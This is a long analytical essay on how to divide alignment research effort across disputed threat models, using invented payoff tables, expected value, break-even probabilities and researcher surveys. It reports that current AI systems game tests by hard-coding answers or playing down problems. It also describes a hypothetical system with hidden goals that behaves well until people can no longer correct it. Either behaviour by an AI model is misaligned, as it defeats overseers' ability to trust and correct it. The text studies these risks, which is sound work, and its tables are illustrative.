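# Minimax regret and portfolio reasoning for allocating alignment research effort

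## The choice among research directions when the threat is disputed

AI alignment research is the effort to make advanced AI systems reliably do what people intend, and to prevent harmful behaviour that nobody asked for. Its gravest concern is catastrophe. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a list of open problems from a company that builds such systems, gives mass loss of life and permanent loss of human control as examples. Researchers have to do much of this work before the dangerous systems exist. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a research plan from Google DeepMind, call this an "evidence dilemma": preparation has to start before there is clear evidence of the capabilities that would make it necessary. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as skilled people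 across most mental work.)

Alignment researchers choose problems based on arguments about the future, and they disagree about those arguments. A problem that looks vital on one account of how things go wrong can look nearly worthless on another. Decision theorists have developed several rules for choosing under this kind of uncertainty. One is minimax regret, which selects the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best choice available. Investors use a related approach when they divide their money across a portfolio because they don't know which holding will do well. Both approaches bear on how the field should divide people, money and computing power among lines of alignment work.

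### Threat models

A threat model explains how an AI system could cause a catastrophe, in enough detail that a reader can work out what would prevent it. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, compares threat modelling to NASA's risk modelling. Engineers ask how a space mission could go badly wrong, and they take any plausible failure seriously without having to show that it will happen.

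Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, splits a threat model into two parts. The development model describes how people get to powerful AI, for instance by gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network in many small steps to improve its score on training data. The risk model describes how that AI then leads to catastrophe. A researcher needs the risk model to find a solution and the development model to make that solution fit real systems. For example, a solution that works only on hand-written programs won't help if the dangerous system is a trained network. Shah conceded that the field did not yet have compelling examples of either part.

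In *Clarifying AI X-risk* ("X-risk" is short for existential risk), DeepMind's AGI safety team reviewed published threat models to get a better basis for coming up with research projects and ranking them.

Two accounts, both simplified from Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), are enough to make the difficulty plain.

The first is *visible failures*. Developers can train a system towards anything they can measure quickly, but they can't quickly measure much of what people care about. Christiano's example is a voter named Bob. A campaign can discover by trial and error which messages get Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. A similar gap separates reported crimes from actual crimes, and wealth on paper from control over resources. As AI systems get better at raising the measured quantity, it becomes a worse guide to what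 it was meant to measure, until, for example, an automated police service keeps complaints low by suppressing them. For a while people notice and repair the measures. Eventually the repairs become too complicated for human judgement, and people lose control over where society is going, possibly without there ever being a moment when everybody agrees that something has gone wrong.

Whether the damage is visible therefore depends on the judge. It accumulates in the systems' everyday behavior, where a good enough judge could see it, and no system is holding back until a better opportunity arises. Small versions already occur. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current systems routinely write the answers to test cases straight into their code, train on the test set or play down problems in order to score well. Redwood interprets these habits as signs of a motivation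 to score well that could itself become dangerous, so they don't settle which threat model is right.

In the second account, here called *hidden goals*, training searches through a huge number of possible systems and keeps whatever scores well. If the search finds a system that wants influence and understands its own situation, that system will also score well, because good scores are how it gets deployed and trusted. Its developers can't tell from the scores alone whether it is such a system or one that wants what they want. It behaves well while people can still correct it and stops when they no longer can. Christiano expects that point to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when many automated systems fail together and people cannot recover.

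Christiano wrote that he did not know how often training would produce such a system. One reason for worry is that many different goals make influence useful, while the intended goal is a narrow target. On the other hand, training changes a system gradually, so the system might settle into roughly the right behaviour before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He still found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. A reader who finds the gradualness argument more convincing will put far less weight on hidden goals, and no experiment on present systems obviously forces either that reader or Christiano to change their view.

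### Three research directions and an invented table

A research direction is a line of alignment work to which someone can assign people, money or computing power. Three broad directions serve as an example.

*Oversight work* aims to improve judgement of what AI systems produce, including work that is too hard for the judge to do. Anthropic compares the problem to a student who is cleverer than the teacher and learns to write answers that earn high marks, even when the student knows they are wrong. Developers train on a score R, which differs systematically from the true quality R\*, and a capable system can learn to exploit the difference. Researchers try to build a new score R′ that is closer to R\*, for instance by giving human evaluators AI assistants, and then repeat the step. If the visible failures account is right, this addresses the root problem, which is the gap between R and R\*.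 If the hidden goals account is right, it does much less, because a system that is already putting on an act for its judges will do the same for better judges. Christiano makes the general point that giving more influence to systems that seem nice makes seeming nice the best strategy for getting influence.

*Hidden-goal detection* tries to determine whether a well-behaved system would keep behaving well. Anthropic considers a model that could carry out extremely harmful actions but generally avoids them in the laboratory, and asks what would make its developers comfortable releasing it widely. One approach is to study the model's internal computation to see whether it reaches good answers for the right reason. If failures are visible, this work has little to find, because no system is hiding a goal.

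*General tools* are methods that help somewhat under either account of the threat. Shah and colleagues say that interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network), uncertainty estimation and safer design patterns can strengthen other safety measures. Interpretability could equally be classed as detection, so it would be a mistake to treat these three directions as real programmes with real budgets.

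All numbers in the example table are invented for illustration. Each entry shows how many percentage points the probability of catastrophe would fall if all of the next 100 researchers joined that direction.

| Research direction | If visible failures is correct | If hidden goals is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight work | 10 | 2 |
| Hidden-goal detection | 1 | 8 |
| General tools | 5 | 5 |

Each column is a *state*, a way the world may turn out to be. Here, the states differ in which threat model is correct. A state determines how catastrophe would happen if it did, but does not make it certain. Each entry is a *payoff*, the benefit of a direction in a given state. Suppose the visible failures model is correct and the probability of catastrophe without the new researchers would be 30 percent (another invented figure). Assigning all 100 researchers to oversight work would reduce it to 20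 percent.

In the left column, oversight work is the best use of the 100 people and detection is the worst, while in the right column they swap places. Two researchers could agree on every number in the table and still give opposite advice because they believe different threat models.

*Regret* is the payoff of the best option in a given state minus the payoff of the option chosen. If the field assigns everyone to oversight and the hidden-goals view turns out to be correct, the regret is 8 − 2 = 6 points.

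The table relies on two simplifications. The first is that payoffs are proportional to effort, so 50 researchers on oversight achieve half of what 100 would (5 points under visible failures and 1 under hidden goals). Real research rarely works like that. The first few people in a neglected area may find the easy results, or a project may achieve nothing until it reaches a certain size. But proportionality is a good starting point because it keeps the arithmetic simple and lets us see exactly what changes when we drop it.

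The second simplification is that exactly one of two threat models is correct. Christiano expects his two problems to interact, and sees no clean line between a measure that has broken down completely and a system that isn't pursuing the measure at all. One reader replied to his essay with five further scenarios, including AI-driven propaganda that leaves people effectively insane. Bales's own threat model fits neither column. Disinformation, wider access to dangerous weapons, growing inequality and other harms from AI make one another worse until together they amount to a catastrophe, and the model assumes that no AI agent has insatiable goals. All three research directions might do rather little in that world. One could add a third column for it and apply the decision rules in the same way, but this works only for threats that someone has already thought of.

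### Known probabilities and deep uncertainty

If the field knew the probabilities of its two columns, as a casino knows the probability of each number on its roulette wheel, the choice would be fairly routine. The field would calculate each direction's *expected value*, the average of its payoffs weighted by the probability of each state, and pick the direction with the highest.

The field may face *deep uncertainty*, which *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study of long-term policy, defines as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of how the situation works, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. Alignment has some of each. Researchers disagree about the model, including how training shapes a system's goals, and they differ widely on how likely the various threat models are.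 The value of outcomes is also open to argument. Christiano grants that people living through the slow catastrophe could reasonably dispute whether the AI systems' purposes were so much worse than those of company shareholders or corrupt officials.

Some people argue that a careful person can always assign a probability to a belief, however shaky, and then use expected value as usual. Four other approaches are available to people who doubt this or want a check on it.

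- *Maximin*, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s, picks the option whose worst payoff is highest.
- *Minimax regret*, which another statistician, Leonard Savage, put forward in 1951, picks the option whose largest regret over all states is smallest.
- *Robust decision making* comes from RAND, an American policy research institute, and Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, presents it as a way of using computers to test plans against a great many possible futures, so that planners can find where the plans fail and revise them.
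- *Diversification* comes from finance, where Harry Markowitz showed in 1952 how an investor can lower the risk of a whole *portfolio* by combining assets that do not rise and fall together; in alignment, the portfolio is the division of the field's effort among research directions.

### Who does the allocating

The division of effort in alignment research is the sum of decisions that funders, laboratories and individual people make, mostly separately. Nobody has 100 researchers to assign, though the phrase "the next 100 researchers" suggests that somebody does.

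According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new organisation for rigorous alignment research. Coefficient Giving already hedges somewhat, though more over when transformative AI will arrive than over threat models. One team plans for it to arrive within the next few years, while the other teams spread their work across a range of possible timelines.

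Smaller sums come from the Alignment Project, which pools money from governments, companies and philanthropists. Its first round totalled over £27 million for more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. The fund accepts work on two problems listed in the institute's *Our priority research areas*: stopping AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and designing systems that don't attempt them. In a February 2026 UK government press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Mia Glaese of OpenAI, which backs the fund, called for "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". This is an argument for diversification, but she didn't specify how many teams should test which assumptions.

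Laboratories rank research directions partly according to their own position. Shah and colleagues exclude what they call structural risks, which are harms that arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, partly because a single developer can do little about them. They also think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they concentrate on measures that developers can easily add to current training methods. A university group that expects more time and has no product to protect could sensibly rank the same problems differently.

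An individual researcher choosing a job can usually join only one direction, so she cannot split her effort 61 to 39. She also chooses after other people have made their choices. The relevant measure for her is *marginal value*, meaning what one more unit of effort adds given the work already under way. Under the proportional assumption, marginal value is constant, so one extra person on oversight adds 0.1 points in the left column of the invented table, however many people already work on it. Without that assumption, the best direction for her depends on which directions everyone else chose.

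A single grantmaker who can fund several research directions at once faces a problem much closer to the field's than to a job-seeker's. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, estimates that one new grantmaker would likely direct more than $30 million in the first year, though Coefficient Giving has an incentive to make the job sound important. Most researchers can't fund several directions at once, so a division of effort that is sensible for the field might be no guide to what any one of them should work on.

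Which rule should govern the choice when nobody can establish which column of the table matches reality? And is the rule meant for the field as a whole or for one person in it?

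## Expected value across threat models

To calculate an expected value, the field needs one number that the example table doesn't contain: the probability that the visible failures model is correct. Call it p. The table has only two states, so the probability of hidden goals is 1 − p. The expected values are then:

- Oversight work: 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p
- Hidden-goal detection: 1p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 7p
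- General tools: 5p + 5(1 − p) = 5

The expected value of oversight work, 2 + 8p, rises with p, while that of detection work, 8 − 7p, falls. The two are equal at p = 0.4, where each is worth 5.2 points. The expected values below, given for a few probabilities, are illustrative because the payoffs are invented.

| p | Oversight work | Hidden-goal detection | General tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 6.6 | 5 |
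| 0.4 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 7.6 | 3.1 | 5 |

Oversight work is best above 0.4, and detection is best below it. General tools are the only direction that does decently in both states, but they are never best, even at 0.4, where the other two tie. This is because fifty researchers on oversight and fifty on detection would achieve 5.5 points under visible failures and 5 under hidden goals, which is at least as good as general tools in each state.

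Expected value doesn't by itself favour such a split, though. As long as payoffs are proportional to effort, a mixture of two directions is worth the weighted average of the two, so it can't beat the better one. (Diminishing returns would change that.)

### The break-even probability

The figure of 0.4 can also be calculated from the payoff differences in each column. Choosing oversight over detection gains 9 points if visible failures is correct (10 − 1) and loses 6 if hidden goals is correct (8 − 2). The break-even probability of visible failures is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, or 6 / (6 + 9) = 0.4.

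Doctors face the same calculation when they don't know whether a patient is ill. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) shows how to use a treatment's benefits and risks to derive the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat. If the treatment helps sick patients a lot and does healthy ones little harm, this threshold is low, and the doctor should treat even when the disease is fairly unlikely. Doctors should be much more confident in the diagnosis before giving a dangerous treatment with modest benefits.

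A doctor whose treatment threshold is 0.4 doesn't have to settle whether the probability of disease is 0.6 or 0.9. Similarly, researchers who are sure that p lies between 0.6 and 0.9 can choose oversight work without agreeing on the exact figure, because this decision depends only on which side of the break-even point p is on.

When p is close to 0.4, misjudging which side of 0.4 it falls on loses little expected value. At p = 0.42, oversight leads detection by only 0.3 points. The wrong choice could still lose 6 or 9 points, depending on which state is real, but someone choosing before the state is known has little reason to prefer either option.

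The rule is much less useful to two researchers who put p at 0.2 and 0.7. The first expects detection to beat oversight by 3 points, and the second expects oversight to beat detection by 4.5. Both have done the arithmetic correctly. They could average their probabilities to get 0.45, which favours oversight by 0.75 points, but they would need a reason to weight the two opinions equally. If the first researcher's opinion gets 60 percent of the weight, the average is exactly 0.4 and the directions tie; if it gets any more, detection wins. The group's choice therefore depends on how it weighs its members' judgement, and even this assumes that there is a correct p.

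### What goes into a payoff

Each entry in the table combines several judgements. For example, under visible failures, oversight work reduces an invented 30 percent probability of catastrophe by 10 points. Suppose that oversight methods would prevent two-thirds of those catastrophes if they were used everywhere, a reduction of 20 points. If there is a three-quarters chance that developers would use them, the expected reduction falls to 15 points. If other people would have done a third of the work anyway, it falls to 10.

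These factors multiply, so a single factor near zero is enough to make the payoff small. If an excellent method slows training tenfold, other labs might never adopt it. A method that every developer needs to sell its product may be important but still a poor use of philanthropic money, because the developers will pay for it themselves.

Expected value also depends on how bad each catastrophe is and how good the future is if it is averted. The example table holds both constant. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, lets the second vary across futures in which AI research and development becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For work against AI takeover, it multiplies the reduction in risk by the value of the future if no takeover happens. Its two estimators put that value 30 to 50 percent higher in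 the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because they think a very fast transition is more likely to leave a handful of people in control of nearly everything. On the higher estimate, lowering takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case is worth as much as lowering it by about 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

The same adjustment can change the choice in the example table. Suppose that averting a catastrophe were worth 50% more if the hidden goals model is correct. Multiplying that column by 1.5 gives 3 for oversight, 12 for detection and 7.5 for general tools, and raises the break-even probability from 0.4 to 0.5. A researcher at p = 0.45 would switch from oversight to detection even though her probability estimate has not changed.

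A payoff can also be negative. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes harms from AI systems that are very competent at some task, such as taking over, from harms caused by incompetence, and argues that different threat models force trade-offs between different ideals of alignment. Making a system more capable could fix a harm caused by incompetence but also make a takeover easier. Every entry in the example table is positive, which generously assumes that a badly chosen direction can do no worse than waste effort.

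### Likely threats that deserve little effort

A probable threat model can deserve little work if that work would not change the outcome. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three broad types of scenario. In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are already largely sufficient. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is plausible but a big enough scientific effort can prevent it. In pessimistic scenarios, making advanced AI safe is essentially impossible. Anthropic expected safety research to matter most in the intermediate scenarios.

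This effect can be strong. In a hypothetical case, the optimistic scenario has a probability of 50 percent, the pessimistic one 30 percent and the intermediate one 20 percent. A research programme would lower the risk by 0.5 points in the optimistic scenario, 0 in the pessimistic one and 10 in the intermediate one, so its expected value is 0.25 + 0 + 2 = 2.25 points. Nearly nine-tenths of that comes from the intermediate scenario, even though it is the least likely, so the people running the programme should design it almost entirely for that scenario.

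Technical safety work has zero value in the pessimistic scenario, but other work might still be valuable there. Anthropic's plan for that case was to gather evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent catastrophe and to persuade the world's institutions to stop the development of dangerous systems. Researchers who dismissed every scenario that looked hopeless would neglect this work, which is useful because the technical work fails.

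Working on a threat model also has a smaller payoff if other people will work on it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord made this argument in 2014 about the speed of "takeoff", the time between roughly human-level AI and AI that far exceeds people in almost every area. If takeoff lasts years or decades, society will notice the problem and may do hundreds of times as much safety work as before. The researchers doing that work will also know what kind of system they are dealing with. If takeoff lasts weeks, most of the safety work that ever gets done will be early work. So Cotton-Barratt and Ord advised safety researchers to focus on fast takeoff, including those who think slow takeoff is more likely.

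There may be a similar reason to favour work on hidden goals over work on visible failures. Visible failures build up slowly, so later researchers, regulators and customers have time to respond. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Strategic implications of AI scenarios* adds that gradual, economy-like AI would be harder to influence, as industrialisation arguably was. If both points are right, the 10 in the left column of the example table is too high, and the probability of visible failures above which oversight work has the higher expected value should be more than 0.4.

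Cotton-Barratt and Ord limited their advice to technical work that doesn't change the probability of a fast takeoff. It's a mistake to apply it to strategic choices that could change that probability, because slow takeoff seems so much safer that making it more likely could outweigh everything else. They worried, for example, that publicising the power of self-improving AI as a danger might encourage somebody to build it. The formula 2 + 8p has the same limitation, because it assumes that p stays the same whichever direction the field picks. If training systems to please better judges made hidden goals more common, the field would have to use a lower p for oversight work than for detection.

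Forethought's more recent comparison shows how hard it is to say where effort makes the most difference. Work on short timelines is more neglected, and the risk of takeover there is probably higher, but longer timelines leave room for resources to grow. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, which supports much of this work, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. At those rates, resources would grow twofold to sixfold between 2027 and 2035. Forethought tentatively concludes that experienced people who can start work now have the most leverage on short timelines, while funders should focus on scenarios closer to 2035 because it is difficult to spend tens of billions of dollars well quickly. The payoff in a given scenario can therefore differ between a researcher's time and a foundation's money.

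Ladish offered a bolder version of the advice in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a 2022 reply to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that humanity is very likely doomed. A player who is losing badly at the card game Magic: The Gathering should work out which cards could still win the game (the "outs") and play as though one of them will turn up, because minimising losses would only delay defeat. Ladish thought alignment researchers in a desperate position should look for outs in the same way.

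This works as a reminder to multiply probability by payoff, but it fails when people forget the probability. Someone who assumes that takeoff will be slow, that governments will cooperate and that interpretability will succeed, each with an independent chance of one in five, is planning for a scenario with a less than 1 percent chance of happening. Ladish warned against such comfortable assumptions, but he thought it reasonable to work on one necessary part of a plan even when the other parts were unlikely to succeed. That can be right if the payoff, multiplied by the chance that everything else goes well, is still large enough to justify the work.

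Commenters on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* pointed out that alignment researchers can't list their outs the way card players often can. One noted that an out might be that the next few turns go less badly than expected, in which case ordinary sensible play beats nearly any desperate gamble. Another expected that a hundred people following the advice separately would work at cross-purposes. I think these objections are mostly right, and they apply most strongly to people who are surest that only one kind of plan can work.

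### The value of finding out

Suppose a study could establish the correct threat model before anyone chose a direction. The field would then pick oversight work if failures were visible (10 points) and detection work if goals were hidden (8 points). If p is the probability of visible failures, the expected value before the result is known is 10p + 8(1 − p) = 8 + 2p.

At p = 0.5, the expected payoff with the study is 9 points. Without it, the field's best choice is oversight work, with an expected payoff of 6, so the study is worth 3 points. Decision analysts call this difference the *expected value of perfect information*. It peaks at p = 0.4, where it is 8.8 − 5.2 = 3.6 points. The study is worth 9p below 0.4 and 6(1 − p) above it, so its value approaches zero as the field becomes certain either way.

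The researchers at 0.2 and 0.7 would both value the study at 1.8 points. The exact match is a coincidence of the invented numbers, but researchers who disagree about which direction to fund may well both support funding a study of which of them is right.

Three points is a lot in this example. At p = 0.5, the field could assign up to 33 of the 100 researchers to the study while the others waited for the result, and still benefit, because 67 well-directed researchers would achieve 9 × 0.67 = 6.03 points. This assumes that the answer arrives in time and that the other 67 can work equally well on either direction. The second assumption is optimistic for people who have spent years specialising.

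Real studies are also fallible. One might give the right answer 80 percent of the time, whichever model is correct. Starting from p = 0.5, a result favouring visible failures raises p to 0.8, where oversight work is worth 8.4 points. A result favouring hidden goals lowers p to 0.2, where detection is worth 6.6. The two results are equally likely, so the average is 7.5, and the study is worth 1.5 points, half as much as a perfect one. A study that is right 60 percent of the time is worth nothing, because a result favouring hidden goals lowers p only to 0.4, where oversight work is still as good as detection.

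Prior confidence has a similar effect. If the field starts at p = 0.9, even a contrary result from the 80 percent study leaves p at about 0.69, and the field continues its oversight work. Evidence has value for this choice only if some possible result would change it.

Pauker and Kassirer analyze medical tests in the same way. Tests carry risks, so a doctor should order one only when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. Below the lower threshold the doctor should withhold treatment, and above the upper one treat without testing. In the example table, a perfect study that lowered the payoff by 0.9 points would be worthwhile for p between 0.1 and 0.85.

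For alignment, this is a reason to run experiments on how training shapes a system's goals, even when the experiments make no system safer. It also suggests that the example table undervalues detection, since the 1 and the 8 include only its direct effects. A convincing discovery of a hidden goal that arose in ordinary training would lower p for everyone. Finding nothing would raise p, but only to the extent that the method was likely to find a hidden goal if one existed.

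In 2023, Anthropic said that learning which kind of scenario it faced was one of its top priorities. It wanted better ways to tell how safe a system is, as well as better ways to make systems safe. It also warned that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. If so, experiments on weaker systems could resemble the 60 percent study, and more informative experiments might come too late to redirect anyone.

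### Coherence, repetition and invented inputs

The payoffs in the example table are reductions in the probability of catastrophe, so their expected value is the reduction in the overall probability of catastrophe. At p = 0.5, oversight work lowers that probability by 6 points and general tools lower it by 5. Someone who cares only about whether a catastrophe happens therefore has no reason to prefer general tools for their steadier payoff.

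Savage gave a more general defence in 1954, three years after he put forward minimax regret. He proved that a person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms of consistent choice will choose as if maximising expected value, using some probability for each state and some numerical measure of how good each outcome is. Under one of these axioms, a result that two options share in some state should make no difference to the choice between them.

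The example table shows the kind of inconsistency that the theorem rules out. Suppose a funder measures success in percentage points and prefers general tools to both oversight work and detection. The first preference makes sense only if p is below 0.375, and the second only if p is above about 0.43, so no single probability can justify both. The funder could reply that the axioms are too strict or that p isn't a single number, but would then need to justify the choice some other way.

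Savage's theorem doesn't help anyone choose p, however. The researchers who set p at 0.2 and 0.7 can both satisfy every axiom and still disagree about what to fund.

Another common argument for maximizing expected value is that luck evens out over many choices. A funder who makes hundreds of grants, each with an independent chance of success, will almost certainly do better overall by picking the grants with the highest expected value. This is a good argument when the uncertainty is about whether individual projects will succeed, but a weak one when it is about threat models, because the same threat model is correct for every grant. If the hidden goals threat model is correct, oversight grants all have the low payoff, however many the funder makes. The argument from the overall probability of catastrophe is better here because it doesn't depend on repetition.

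The most serious practical objection is that the result can be no more reliable than its inputs. One of Forethought's estimators put the chance that people with good enough values end up with power in the 2027 case at 57 percent, and the other put it at 16 percent. Both figures assume that the world has already avoided takeover, extreme concentration of power and other catastrophes. Their overall values for that future were 0.21 and 0.044, nearly a fivefold difference. Forethought labels several of the inputs "illegible guesses" and says that making the estimates on a different day could easily have changed which timeline ranked first.

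Yet the two estimators gave fairly similar values for the ratio that the decision depends on. One valued the 2035 future at 1.29 times the 2027 future, and the other at 1.54 times. This is mildly reassuring, because a bias that scales both futures equally cancels out of the ratio. It would be more reassuring if the estimators had worked independently, but at least one of them credits the other with an argument. Working through the factors also helped both of them see how much their answer depended on China's chances of leading under longer timelines, which they said they had not fully appreciated.

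Knowing whether p is above or below 0.4 helps only if 0.4 is the right break-even point, which depends on the payoffs in the example table. If detection were worth 10 points under hidden goals instead of 8, the break-even point would rise to about 0.47. If it were worth 6, general tools would be the best choice for any p between 0.2 and 0.375, though they are never the best choice with the original payoffs.

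## Whether threat-model probabilities are defined well enough to use

The break-even point of 0.4 is useful only if p, the probability of visible failures, is clearly defined and someone can roughly estimate it. So far, nearly all estimates have come from asking AI researchers for their opinions. Their answers differ enormously, partly because the questions varied between surveys.

### Surveys of researchers

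The fullest survey on separate threat models is now six years old. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The three published the results in 2021. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) and to say how likely each of these scenarios was to be the one that had happened:

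- *Superintelligence*: a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of taking over the world, as in Nick Bostrom's book of that name.
- *Influence-seeking*: many AI systems that seek influence fail catastrophically, as in the second half of Christiano's essay.
- *Easy-to-measure goals*: AI systems pursue what people can measure, and people permanently lose some influence over the future, as in the first half of the essay.
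- *War*: developments in AI worsen a war between humans, who then cause the catastrophe themselves.
- *Misuse*: somebody deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war.

A sixth option covered all other scenarios. The first two scenarios roughly match hidden goals in the example table, and the third matches visible failures.

The median answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 percent, and the median for "other" was 20 percent. Few individual researchers thought the five were about equally likely, even though the medians were close. Nearly two-thirds of them gave at least three scenarios 10 percent or less, and for every scenario, at least one respondent gave 70 percent or more. For superintelligence, a quarter of respondents answered 5 percent or less and another quarter 20 percent or more.

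Respondents' answers differed from the mean by 9 to 18 percentage points on average, depending on the scenario. The average difference would have been about 28 points if respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option, so the disagreement was large but well short of total. Respondents also had little confidence in their estimates. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die).

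These figures are out of date. The respondents answered more than two years before ChatGPT's release, and 69 percent of them had already lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since entering the field. No later survey seems to have asked safety researchers to divide their probability among separate threat models.

In a later survey, conducted in 2023, AI Impacts asked a much larger group of AI researchers for the overall probability of extinction or similar disempowerment, and how much concern various scenarios deserved. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results. More than half of the respondents thought misinformation, authoritarian control and worsening inequality, among others, each warranted "substantial" or "extreme" concern. But a person can be extremely concerned about two things without having any view on which is more likely, so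 these ratings can't supply p.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models for the most likely cause of existential risk from AI. Loss of control over AI accounted for 88 percent of the answers. The models also gave similar estimates of the overall risk. The middle 90 percent of their estimates ran from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for human AI researchers on the same question.

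That agreement is poor evidence about AI. As Kauk points out, the models are unlikely to be judging independently, since they learned from much the same human writing, including published surveys of experts. Even a perfectly reliable 88 percent wouldn't help with the example table, because Kauk's description of loss of control includes both AI systems that take flawed objectives to extremes and systems that only appear to be under control, which the table puts in separate columns.

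In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Their beliefs fell into two clusters. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool, and expect that future systems will have no goals of their own and that their owners can always switch them off. People in the other see it as an uncontrollable agent and expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

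Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals give a system similar reasons to preserve itself and gain resources, and 63 percent of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. The survey also asked about scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew it well, 15 percent thought people could always switch off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

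The causation could equally run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. When Field gave respondents a short passage to read, their views hardly changed. His sample is also weak for this purpose, because about one in ten of the people he contacted replied and only 9 percent of respondents were safety researchers.

Still, averaging probabilities across the two clusters might be misleading. A person who thinks AI systems will never have goals has effectively ruled out the hidden goals column, while someone in the other cluster may consider hidden goals the default. An average of their probabilities would describe a view that neither holds, and it would change whenever the surveyor recruited more people from one cluster.

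### Overlaps, omissions and assumed safety work

Even if everyone thought hard about the question and answered honestly, it would still be unclear what their probabilities referred to, because the threat models overlap. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes a route through sudden catastrophe from one through gradual loss of human agency, and argues that each can contribute to the other. Institutions that depend on AI may protect people less well against a catastrophe, and the disruption after a catastrophe may speed up the loss of agency.

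In an invented example, a researcher thinks there is a 30 percent chance that only the visible-failures threat model is correct, a 30 percent chance that only the hidden-goals model is, and a 40 percent chance that both are. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett told respondents to leave a case out of "easy-to-measure goals" if one of the two influence-seeking scenarios also occurred. Under that rule, the researcher's p is 0.3, and detection beats oversight work by 5.9 points to 4.4. Counting those cases would make p 0.7, and oversight work would win by 7.6 to 3.1, even though her beliefs are the same.

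A third column for "both" would be better, but someone would have to estimate the values in it. If either problem were enough to cause a catastrophe, solving one of them might achieve very little. Oversight and detection could be worth 1 point each on their own and 8 points together, and then the value of a mixture would no longer be the weighted average of its parts.

The list of threat models is also incomplete. In the 2020 survey, "other" had a higher median than any named scenario, and most of the scenarios respondents described under it had no public write-up.

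Whether this matters depends on the payoffs in the missing state. Suppose that state has a probability of 25 percent and the two original columns share the rest equally. The original columns then contribute 4.5 points to oversight work, 3.375 to detection and 3.75 to general tools. Oversight stays ahead unless, in the missing state, detection is worth at least 4.5 points more than oversight or general tools are worth at least 3 points more. The second condition is plausible, though this is a guess, because a method that helps under very different threats might also help under one that nobody has described.

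Another difficulty is that Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked for conditional probabilities, meaning how likely each scenario is to have been the cause if a catastrophe has happened. In the example table, p is the probability that a threat model is correct, whether or not the catastrophe follows. The amount of safety work affects the first quantity but not the second.

Here is an invented case. Let p be 0.5, and let the chance of catastrophe be 30 percent if visible failures is correct and 20 percent if hidden goals is. Overall, then, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe from visible failures and a 10 percent chance of one from hidden goals, so visible failures would account for 60 percent of catastrophes. Now suppose that companies do a lot of oversight work for commercial reasons, which cuts the 30 percent to 10. Visible failures would then account for only a third of catastrophes,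 although p is still 0.5. Anyone who mistook the survey answer for p would switch from oversight to detection. (Switching might even be right, since less risk would remain for oversight to remove, but then the payoffs have changed and not p.)

Surveys rarely specify how much safety work respondents should assume. At a public event at Harvard, organisers used the AI Impacts question but added the word "unimpeded" in brackets. The average answer was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists the added word as one likely reason for the gap. It can't be the only one, because the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk and answered more than two years after the researchers did.

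Wording also affected answers in the AI Impacts survey. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause extinction or similar disempowerment. A different group estimated the probability that human inability to control AI would do so. The second event is a special case of the first and can't be more likely, yet its median estimate was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for the first. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave advanced AI at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, according to the published version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Shifts of this size would easily move p across 0.4.

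### How the division into states affects equal weights

Someone who has no idea which threat model is correct may give them all the same probability. In the example table, p is then 0.5, and oversight work scores 6 points while detection scores 4.5.

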